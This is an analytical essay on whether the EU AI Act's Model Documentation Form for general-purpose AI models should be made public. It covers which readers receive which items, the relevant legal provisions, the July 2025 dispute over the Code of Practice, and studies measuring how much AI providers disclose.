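# The objection that the EU's Model Documentation Form keeps information about AI models from the public

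## What the form contains and who may see it

The Model Documentation Form is a template in which developers of general-purpose AI models describe each model, how they trained it, and how much data, computing power and energy the training took. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Businesses that build on a model receive part of its form, and regulators may request nearly all of it, but developers don't have to publish any of it. Civil-society groups object that this prevents outsiders from holding developers to account. Defenders of the Code reply that the AI Act gives no basis for requiring publication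 and that parts of the form are trade secrets.

### The duties behind the form

In the language of the AI Act, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. A company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system, or intends to, is a downstream provider. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text of July 2026, lists four duties that fall on providers of general-purpose models:

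- Under Article 53(1)(a), they must draw up technical documentation and supply it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them, and to national competent authorities, the member states' own regulators. Annex XI sets the minimum contents.
- Under Article 53(1)(b), they must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum.
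- Under Article 53(1)(c), they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Under Article 53(1)(d), they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

The two annexes overlap a good deal. Prighter's *Annex XI* begins with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture and number of parameters, all "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Springlex's *Annex XII* begins with nearly the same items, then covers how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, which matters more to a customer than to a regulator.

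The Code adds no duties to these. The European Commission describes it as guidance on meeting existing obligations, and under Article 53(4) a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, from the working group led by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, states among its objectives that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The chapter turns points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1) into three measures. Measure 1.1 commits signatories, the providers that have signed the Code, to document each model by the time they place it on the market, keep the record current, and retain old versions for ten years after the model's release. Measure 1.2 governs who receives the information, and Measure 1.3 covers its quality, integrity and security. Signatories need not use the form itself, so long as they record everything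 it covers.

### Eight groups of items, three columns

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has eight groups of items. It has three columns of boxes on the right, one each for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, and a cross in a box means the item is intended for that reader.

Under general information, the form's first group, all three readers get the provider's legal name, the model's name and versions, its release dates and, if the provider modified an existing model, the name of that model. Only the authorities get evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash of its files. Under model properties, all three readers get a description of the architecture in about twenty words and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Only the authorities get a longer account of the key design specifications and the reasoning behind them.

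The groups on distribution and use give downstream providers the most information. Like the authorities, downstream providers receive the acceptable use policy, the intended or prohibited uses, and the types of system the model can or cannot be integrated into. Only downstream providers receive the details of how to integrate the model, including the hardware and software it needs. The authorities receive a link to the licence, while downstream providers receive a description of its type.

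On training, the authorities see more than downstream providers do. Only the authorities get the descriptions of the stages and methods of training and what the provider designed the model to optimise for (up to 400 words), and of how and why the provider made its main choices (up to 200 words). In the group on data, downstream providers see three items: the type of data, a set of tick-boxes for its sources (such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data), and a general description of how the provider cleaned and processed it. The authorities also see how the provider obtained and selected the data, how it acquired rights to material from third parties, what subjects, regions and languages the data cover, and what it did to detect illegal content, unlawful processing of personal data, and bias.

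The last two groups, on computing resources and energy, are closed to downstream providers altogether.

Even the AI Office's version consists of summaries, with no recommended answer longer than 400 words. The form also has no field for evaluation results, although these are part of the technical documentation required by Article 53(1)(a). A completed form would therefore not show how a model scored on a test of dangerous capabilities.

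To illustrate the columns, suppose a provider trains a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) on 5.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training uses 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 65 days and about 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ floating point operations for this model.

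| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Size of training data | 5.2 × 10¹² tokens | 5 × 10¹² tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 65 days; 65,000 H100 days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute (operations) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Nothing |
| Training energy | 2.0 × 10³ MWh | 2.0 × 10³ MWh | Nothing |
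| Sources of data | Ticked boxes | Ticked boxes | Ticked boxes |

Even the AI Office's parameter count needs only two significant figures. The coarser figures for national authorities are a little odd, because they receive the energy figure at full precision. Anyone who knows roughly how efficient current chips are could use a figure of 2,000 megawatt-hours to get a better estimate of compute than "10²⁴".

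### How each reader gets access

Signatories of the Code fill in the form and keep it instead of filing it with the AI Office. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the documents that providers should submit, and the form is not among them. The listed documents are notifications of models with systemic risk, requests to reassess that status, reports of serious incidents, two risk-management documents under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and non-signatories' accounts of how they intend to comply.

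The AI Office sees items from the form only when it requests them, and Oliver and Bommasani attach conditions to those requests. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items "strictly necessary" for the current task. National authorities must go through the AI Office and pass the same test. Typically, this happens when a regulator is examining a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, built on another company's model. The AI Office can also ask for necessary information that the form does not cover, and it sets the deadline.

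Downstream providers can get information directly from model providers, without going through a regulator. Model providers should proactively give them the downstream part of the form. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, it can ask, and the signatory must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information limits what the downstream provider can expect to receive.

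Measure 1.2 requires signatories to publish contact details, but these are for the AI Office and downstream providers, rather than the public, to use in requesting information. Signatories are also "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose the documented information to the public, in whole or in part. Because this is only encouragement, a signatory that never considers disclosure breaks no commitment.

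Outsiders also cannot expect a regulator to pass the information on. Article 53(7) extends the confidentiality duty of Article 78 to anything that authorities or downstream providers obtain under Article 53. Article 78, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. There is an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive.

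Providers of some open-source models do not have to complete the form. Article 53(2) exempts them from the duties in points (a) and (b) if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. Anyone can count the parameters of such a model, but its provider does not have to record the energy used to train it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

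### Two other sets of documents

Much of the argument about the form confuses it with other documents. The training summary under Article 53(1)(d) is public by law, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. It gives an overview of the training data and lists the main data collections, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a Commission announcement republished by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The form uses the summary's definitions for its tick-boxes on data sources, and some information may appear in both. But compute, energy and the reasons for design choices are covered in the form, not the summary.

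Signatories do send the AI Office two risk-management documents, the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report. Both concern only models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Framework describes how a provider manages such risks across the company, while the Model Report deals with a particular model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Framework must, for instance, set out who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A complaint that the public cannot see a company's safety testing is therefore mostly about these two documents, and publishing every form in full would not answer it.

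### Dates, signatories and enforcement

The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that providers place on the market from that day. Providers of models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an older model may still lawfully lack the documentation. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, mainly postponed rules for high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Article 53.

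Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, while Meta refused. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made no commitment about the form. Like Meta, it must comply with Article 53 by other means. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain their approach, for instance by comparing it with the Code measure by measure, and warns that they may face more requests for information.

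The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, takes the requests as a sign that it now expects documentation to be ready. But the reported questions were about other subjects. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes questions to some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models in use, and questions to more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal inquiries about copyright. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents,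 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

None of these accounts mentions a request for the form or for items from it, but the AI Office may have received some documentation informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. However, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training summary, which the law requires them to publish.

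## Why critics say outsiders need the form

A rule that providers must publish the form would make sense only if four things are true:

1. Journalists, researchers, campaigners and public bodies do checking that regulators and business customers don't do.
2. The form holds information they need for that checking.
3. Nobody who already receives the form can do the checking for them.
4. Providers won't publish the form merely because the Code encourages them to consider it.

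### Who makes the objection

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on data policy, comes closest to making the whole argument. It gave three rounds of feedback on the Transparency chapter. After the final Code came out, it called for future rules to require public documentation, written so that researchers, civil society organisations and journalists can understand a system's social, ethical and environmental effects. It also wants to add items, such as the names of the organisations that curated and labelled the training data.

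Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies, academics and non-profits, asked for less in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It wanted later versions of the Code to give guidance on what providers should make public, because it expected this information to encourage independent evaluations of models. It welcomed the form, since standard documentation makes models easier to compare. The coalition went further in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, arguing that private disclosure alone cannot create the same accountability as public transparency. But that report is about the effects of models after release, which the form mostly does not cover.

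The demand to publish the form itself seems to have fewer backers than the general complaint about secrecy. CDT Europe, a digital rights group in Brussels, objected in 2024 that the first draft did not give downstream providers details of design choices, checks for biased data and test results, but it did not ask for the public to have them too. (The final form fills few of these gaps.) The human rights group WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), welcomed the final Code for requiring "publicly accessible documentation" of models, although the Code has no such requirement. When civil society groups and academics called for more public transparency in July 2025, they emphasized risk-management documents, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code for AI* (2025).

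The theory behind the objection predates the Code. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) criticised the AI Act while it was still a proposal. The paper argues that accountability starts when people outside an organisation obtain reliable information about it. They can then question the organisation, which should face consequences if its answers fall short. Secrecy rules that give only selected readers access prevent everyone else from starting this process. The paper calls disclosure necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since somebody still has to use the information.

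### Checking that regulators and customers leave undone

Regulators mainly check whether companies obey the law, but the law sets no limit on some of what the form covers. For example, the AI Act requires providers to record how much energy they used for training but doesn't cap the amount, so an official who reads a figure of 2,000 megawatt-hours has no rule to compare it with. It is up to voters, buyers and the press to judge whether that is too much. Business customers mostly care whether the model works in their product and keeps them within the law.

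Outsiders already do some of this work. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared 39 language models for use by German public bodies. They work for the state-owned company Bundesdruckerei and had noticed that public bodies often chose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin. They scored the models on accuracy, energy use and how much each provider makes public. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) found that users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, have posted allegations that particular models break the AI Act. Such posts are rare, since only 73 of more than a million discussion threads matched the search for mentions of the Act, and the researchers did not verify the allegations.

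The form matters for facts about how a company made a model, which people can't observe by using it. Outsiders can do much of their other checking without the form. For example, anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for biased answers or false statements.

### A journalist, a city and a researcher

Suppose a journalist wants to know how much electricity a provider used to train its latest model. The form has a field for the figure and another for how the provider measured or estimated it. If the provider cannot work out the figure because a cloud or chip company holds the data, it must state what information it lacks. Only the authorities can obtain these answers, and they must keep confidential information to themselves. Companies that build on the model do not receive the answers, so a source at one of them could not pass them on to the journalist.

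Without the form, the journalist could estimate the energy from the model's size and the amount of training data, but only if the provider has published both. The official figure would cover only training, not the electricity the model uses afterwards. Providers also choose their own methods of calculating the figure until the Commission adopts a standard one, so their figures may not be comparable.

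When a city buys a finished chatbot to answer residents' questions, the firm that built the chatbot is the downstream provider and receives part of the form, but the city receives none of it. If the city's own IT department had built the same chatbot on the same model, the city would be the downstream provider and would receive that part.

The city would want to know which uses the model's provider intends or prohibits, what types of system the model suits, where the training data came from, which languages the data cover, and what the provider did about bias. The chatbot firm can see the uses, the types of system and the general sources of data. Only the authorities can see the languages and the work on bias. The city can refuse to buy unless the firm shares what it knows, where confidentiality allows, but that would not help with the languages or the work on bias.

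Busuioc and colleagues describe what can happen when a public body uses software it can't examine. Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When victims tried to challenge the system, they were told that officials could not access its inputs. That algorithm was not a general-purpose model, and the form wouldn't explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer, but the form would help a city decide what to buy.

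Finally, a researcher who studies safeguards against bias could use the form's entries on how the provider selected its training data, detected unsuitable sources and dealt with bias in the data, and on what it designed the model to optimise for. The authorities can request all of this information, but downstream providers can't see any of it. The researcher can still find bias by testing the model, but can't tell whether the provider tried to prevent it. If the form stated that the provider had balanced its data across dialects, the researcher could test the model on those dialects.

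The AI Office could in principle do this work itself, but the limits on its requests and its duty of confidentiality would hinder it. Another option is to give access only to vetted researchers. ODI points to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets up such a process for data from large online platforms. A similar scheme for the form would help the researcher without making anything public, though the journalist and the city would probably get nothing from it.

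Existing recipients are therefore a poor substitute for the journalist and the researcher, and a partial one for the city.

### How much a published form would tell people

Providers answer much of the form with short descriptions in their own words, which they could fill with generalities. ODI itself gives the example of a box for a "general description" of the data's scope and main characteristics, and warns of "transparency washing", in which a company appears open without becoming more accountable. It proposes replacing such boxes with specific criteria and predefined categories. It also wants answers in a machine-readable format, so that software can collect and compare them. If 20 providers had to answer the same narrow question about how they filtered their data, an evasive answer would be easy to spot. ODI would also add guidance for small organisations, which have fewer people to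 write documentation.

These changes matter most for the researcher, who depends on written descriptions. The journalist needs a number, and the form already requires one.

Ordinary users might gain little directly from a published form. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28 percent of the users felt that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of the builders and 49 percent of the policy group. The researchers argue for moving beyond static documents, and cite earlier work in which dense technical information overwhelmed people without technical training. Publishing a form designed for regulators wouldn't solve that problem, but it would help people who can interpret the form for others, which is roughly what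 the critics intend.

A more serious worry is that providers would write less if they knew the public would read it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of AI companies' openness, suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that reporting a model's risks could expose them to legal claims. If every answer became public, the AI Office might get a worse document than it does now. But the form already has different columns for different readers, and a fourth column for the public could leave the confidential answers as they are. Providers would probably still write cautiously in the public column, though figures for energy and compute are harder to make vague.

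The provider's answers on the form may also be untrue. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, in which people see the original documents, from communication, in which the keeper of a secret describes it to them. They think communication is open to manipulation because outsiders can't check the account. A published form would be communication in this sense, because it consists of the provider's own summaries.

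Publication does make some checks possible, however. The model in the earlier example was trained on 1,000 H100 chips for 65 days, or 1.56 million chip-hours, so 2,000 megawatt-hours works out at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. This is plausible for a chip rated at 700 watts, once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. If the provider had written 200 megawatt-hours, the result would be about 130 watts per chip, and readers would have good reason to doubt the figure. Readers can't run this kind of check on a sentence about how carefully a company filtered its data.

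### What providers publish by choice

No new rule would be needed if providers published the information voluntarily. Dalerci and colleagues provide the closest test of whether they do. They turned items from the form into 20 questions, such as whether a provider gives a model's release date, licence and training energy, and added one on whether the provider had signed the Code. They searched the websites, technical papers and model cards (public fact sheets about a model) of 13 providers. Each answer scored 0 points for no information, 1 for partial information and 2 for clear, verifiable information, so the maximum was 42.

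The 39 models scored between 18 and 38, with an average of 26.9. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the AI Act in mind, came first. The table gives the average share of available points for five of the subjects.

| Subject | All 39 models | 18 models from signatories | 21 models from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Distribution and access | 81.2% | 76.8% | 84.9% |
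| Use and deployment | 54.3% | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 48.4% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 11.5% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The missing information is close to what the three outsiders would want to know. Providers published nothing about training energy for 84.6 percent of the models and nothing about reducing bias for 38.5 percent. Only one model came with a description of the types of AI system it suits.

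Signatories averaged 27.6 points and non-signatories 26.3. The lead comes entirely from the question about signing, which was worth 2 points. Without it, signatories averaged 25.6, slightly less than non-signatories.

This doesn't show that signing makes companies more secretive. The signatories in the sample mostly sell access to their models, while the non-signatories include more developers who release a model's parameters for anyone to download. Releasing the parameters reveals much about the architecture, whether or not the developer cares about transparency.

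The scores have other weaknesses. The team checked its sources between March and May 2026, according to Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, a shorter paper on the same work. That was before the Commission could impose fines. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, were also released before the Code existed, so their providers had no form to publish at the time. Scoring also involved judgement. An automated scorer initially disagreed with the human scores on 27.4 percent of answers. This fell to 16.2 percent after the team revised the scores and added scoring notes, though the researchers describe it as a measure of consistency rather than accuracy. Such disagreements are unlikely to explain the result on energy, since it is fairly easy to see whether a provider has published a figure.

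The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, provides similar evidence. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. Their team includes Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the Code's Transparency chapter. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the team researched the other six. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4 percent of the time, and the companies could then respond.

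The average score was 40.69 out of 100. Companies averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they acquired their data, 15 percent for disclosing the data's properties, such as size and languages, and 26 percent for compute, a category that includes energy. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, all signatories, scored zero on compute. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much energy they used for training.

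The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop exaggerates the decline in openness, because the team replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs reported using 570 to 760 megawatt-hours in 2024 and gave no energy figure in 2025. The index is also weak evidence of whether the Code's encouragement works, since the team gathered most of its information before or shortly after the Code came out.

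Some organisations publish without a legal duty, so publication is feasible for at least some companies. IBM scored 95 on the index and met every indicator on data and compute, and ODI reports that Hugging Face and others quickly released documentation in the EU's format. The evidence suggests that encouragement persuades companies already inclined to be open but leaves large gaps in what others disclose, especially on energy. The Commission's new power to impose fines may not close these gaps, because the Commission can't fine a provider for keeping the form private.

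## Whether the AI Act allows the Code to require publication

Nothing in the AI Act requires providers to publish the form. Defenders of the Code go further and say the Code couldn't have required publication either. The text of the Act supports them on what providers must do, but much less on what a voluntary code may ask for.

### The argument from the text

The defenders argue from the Code's purpose that it can't require publication if the Act doesn't. According to the European Commission, the Code offers guidance on existing duties without "imposing additional burdens".

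Article 53 also specifies that the documentation is for the authorities, in point (a), and for downstream providers, in point (b). Neither point mentions the public. The recital that accompanies point (a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, names the same authorities.

The omission looks deliberate, because other parts of the same article explicitly address publication. Point (d) requires providers to publish a summary of the content used for training, and Article 53(2) exempts open-source models only if their providers publish certain information.

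The history of the Act supports the same conclusion. In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament wanted developers to register "foundation models", the term it then used, in a public EU database. Entries would have described the data sources, computing power, training time and test results, including much of what the form now covers and some things it does not. The final Act has no such register for general-purpose models, only a public list of those with systemic risk. A court asked to read a duty to publish into Article 53 would probably notice that Parliament had proposed something similar and failed to get it.

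The confidentiality rules in Article 78, which defenders also cite, are weak support. In their note to the March 2025 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver and Bommasani (2025) explain that the rules bind the recipients of information from the form. A provider that publishes its own answers isn't a recipient. The Code also encourages signatories to consider publishing their answers, which would make little sense if Article 78 prohibited it.

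### The dispute of July 2025

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, the Commission presented the main changes in the final version at an online meeting. Signatories of an open letter sent the next day objected to the deletion of public transparency provisions, which they said the Commission had described as having no legal basis in the Act. They asked the Commission to return to the wording of the second or third draft. The first to sign were six organisations, including SaferAI and The Future Society, and four individuals. The letter appears in the European Writers' Council's *EWC and European Human and Civil Rights Organisations urge Commissioner Virkkunen* (2025).

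Members of the European Parliament soon objected too. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported that a cross-party group had sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and other provisions. Caitlin Andrews, writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, named Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara and Axel Voss among the group. The group complained that the Commission hadn't consulted Parliament on the changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full text. Meanwhile, the technology trade group CCIA Europe objected that the final Code still went beyond the Act.

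On 16 July, Benifei and McNamara, who co-chair Parliament's working group on the Act, changed their position and accepted the Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

The open letter defended publication of the Framework and the Model Report, the two risk-management documents, and didn't mention the form. The third draft didn't require providers to publish the form. It encouraged signatories, in almost the same words as the final text, to consider disclosure. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that took part in the drafting, objected at the time that providers would only have to disclose "contact details". Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* lists later changes to the Transparency chapter, including a 14-day deadline for answering downstream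 providers and more emphasis on protecting confidential information.

The text published on 10 July suggests that "deletion" was too strong a word even for the risk-management documents. The main document of the third draft (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) had a separate commitment on public transparency, under which signatories would publish information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks where this was necessary for assessing and mitigating those risks. The final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) moved the subject into a broader commitment on documentation. Signatories must still publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" for the same purpose. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their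 safeguards, and they needn't publish a summary for a model that is at least about as safe as an accepted reference model. Either the presentation on 3 July overstated the change, or the drafters restored something during the following week.

### Whether the letter's arguments apply to the form

The letter's best argument comes from Article 56(2)(d), under which the AI Office should aim for codes that cover the assessment and management of systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof". That is a plausible basis for asking providers to publish risk-management documents. But providers also fill in the form for ordinary general-purpose models. The only provision in *Article 56* on the information behind the form is that codes should cover ways of keeping it up to date.

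Article 95(2) does not support requiring publication of either the form or the risk-management documents. The letter cites it to show that codes must include elements of the EU's ethics guidelines, which favour transparency. But Article 95 concerns codes of conduct, through which companies voluntarily apply extra requirements to AI systems. The General-Purpose AI Code is a code of practice for models, and Article 56 governs it.

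The letter also relies on two broad statements of purpose. One is Article 1 of the Act, which includes trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for fundamental rights among the Act's aims. A court could use this to interpret an ambiguous provision, but Article 53 is clear about who receives the documentation. The other is Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which directs the EU to adopt measures promoting consumers' right to information but doesn't itself oblige a company to publish anything. It would be more useful for persuading legislators to change the Act.

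Finally, the letter's signatories argue that publication would be proportionate. Under EU law, a measure is proportionate if it suits its aim, no milder measure would work equally well, and its burdens are not excessive compared with its benefits. The signatories say publication would help society find flaws in companies' risk management and prepare defences. They see no other way to inform people about risks those people never agreed to. They also think the extra burden would be minor, because companies already write the documents for the AI Office.

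The point about cost applies fairly well to the form, since signatories must already keep the information, though the letter doesn't consider what a company might lose if its competitors read the documents. The letter's fallback proposal, to supply documents to anyone who asks, also applies fairly well. The point about systemic risk applies poorly, because knowing that a company used 2,000 megawatt-hours to train a model doesn't help anyone prepare for a cyberattack. Supporters of a public form would need another aim, such as environmental scrutiny or better public purchasing, and would have to explain why access for vetted researchers wouldn't be enough. In any case, proportionality limits how the EU uses its powers, so it can't create a power to require publication where the Act gives none.

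### What a voluntary code could ask for

The Code could still ask for more than the Act requires. Article 56 says that codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so those obligations are a minimum. The drafters used some of this freedom when they included a commitment to publish risk summaries. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but not to publish anything. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still found the Code adequate in their assessment, published on 1 August 2025. If the Code could include a commitment to publish only where the Act requires publication, the commitment on risk summaries would not have been allowed either.

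A defender could answer that these summaries serve a duty in the Act, because signatories only have to publish them where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. It's harder to say which duty a public form would serve, since the AI Office can demand the information directly.

The duty to inform downstream providers is the most promising legal basis for requiring publication. It covers companies that only intend to build on a model, which could be almost any company. Putting the downstream part of the form on a website would be an easy way to reach them all. The Code could have made publication of that part the default and let providers withhold confidential answers. A city buying a chatbot could then see the model's intended uses and general data sources without asking its supplier. Journalists and researchers would gain little, because the answers they want are in the form's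 columns for authorities.

A commitment to publish the authorities' columns as well would go beyond what Article 53 requires, and the Commission could reasonably see it as one of the additional burdens it had promised to avoid. But I know of no provision that prohibits such a voluntary commitment, so whether to include it is mostly a choice about what the Code is for.

Requiring publication also carried a practical risk. Companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, and any that refused because of the requirement would have no commitment to publish anything. A milder option was to ask signatories to publish the form or explain why they hadn't, which would still have been firmer than encouraging them to consider publication.

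### The document that is already public

Defenders can also point out that the training summary is already meant for the public. This is a good answer only if the summary covers what outsiders want to know and providers publish it.

Hugging Face published an early example of a training summary for its small language model SmolLM3-3B. The summary follows the AI Office's template and is not a completed Model Documentation Form. The table compares the two documents on some questions outsiders might ask.

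| Question | SmolLM3's training summary | Who gets the answer in the form |
|---|---|---|
| How much training data? | 11 trillion tokens | Authorities only |
| Which languages? | Six main languages and at least nine others | Authorities only |
| What did the provider do about illegal content? | A general description | Authorities only |
| What did it do about bias? | Nothing stated | Authorities only |
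| How much energy did training use? | Nothing stated | Authorities only |
| What are the intended uses? | Nothing stated | Authorities and downstream providers |

The city would learn from a summary like this which languages the data cover, which even its chatbot supplier wouldn't learn from the form. The researcher would get links to eight large datasets, and inspecting them directly may be more useful than reading a provider's description.

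The journalist would get no energy figure but could try to estimate one. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took roughly 2 × 10²³ operations. At the same efficiency as the 72-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, training would have used about 180 megawatt-hours. The method fails if a company keeps its parameter count secret. The template also lets providers tick a broad range for the amount of data instead of giving a number.

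Many providers were slow to publish any summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect. They used search engines and checked model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages. They found four summaries, for SmolLM3, the Swiss Apertus models, the Polish model Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also assessed a Microsoft document about Phi-4 that resembled the template but didn't claim to be the required summary.

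The researchers may have missed some summaries, since providers have no single place to publish them. Providers of older models still had time to comply. But the researchers note that many major providers had released updated models since the template came out.

The documents also varied in quality. The researchers scored each one against up to 242 criteria, weighted by how important they judged each criterion to be. Apertus's document scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness, while Microsoft's got 33 and 25 percent. To a question about the use of public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the law on personal information. In *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)* (2026), the same researchers say that low-quality summaries probably don't meet the legal duty.

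Some developers still had no training summary by August 2026, and the Commission had approached them about it. The summary is therefore only a partial substitute for the form, even when it exists. Its slow start should also concern the critics, because a legal duty to publish the form might produce little without enforcement.

### Ways to make the form public

People can ask EU institutions for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. But the law covers only documents that an institution holds, meaning those it has drawn up or received. The AI Office therefore has nothing to release until it requests and receives some of a form's contents. Even then, the law protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

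The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about July 2027. An updated Code could replace the encouragement with a commitment, but the third draft noted that signatories would have to sign any update, and some might decline.

It is less clear whether the Commission can insist on a particular change. A member of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that the Act requires providers to record energy use, while the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could judge the Code only as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry, asked the Commission to clarify its position, and requested a meeting by 20 March 2026. The complaint matters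 to the journalist because publishing the form wouldn't reveal an energy figure the provider had been free to leave out.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code general validity across the EU. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that a committee of experts from the member states could reject the approval by a qualified majority. Approval would give the Code more weight, but its existing text only encourages publication.

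The Commission has more power over what the form contains. Article 53(6) lets it amend the lists of required information in Annexes XI and XII to reflect technological developments. It could, for example, add training energy to the information that downstream providers receive. It couldn't add the public as a recipient, because Article 53 itself specifies the recipients. Lawmakers cite EU court rulings for a similar principle in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025): essential rules belong in the basic legislation, and legislators may not delegate them.

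Expanding the training summary may be easier, because the AI Office writes the template and providers' answers become public. It could add a question about how providers dealt with bias in their data, which would help the researcher. It couldn't add one about energy, because the summary must be about the content used for training.

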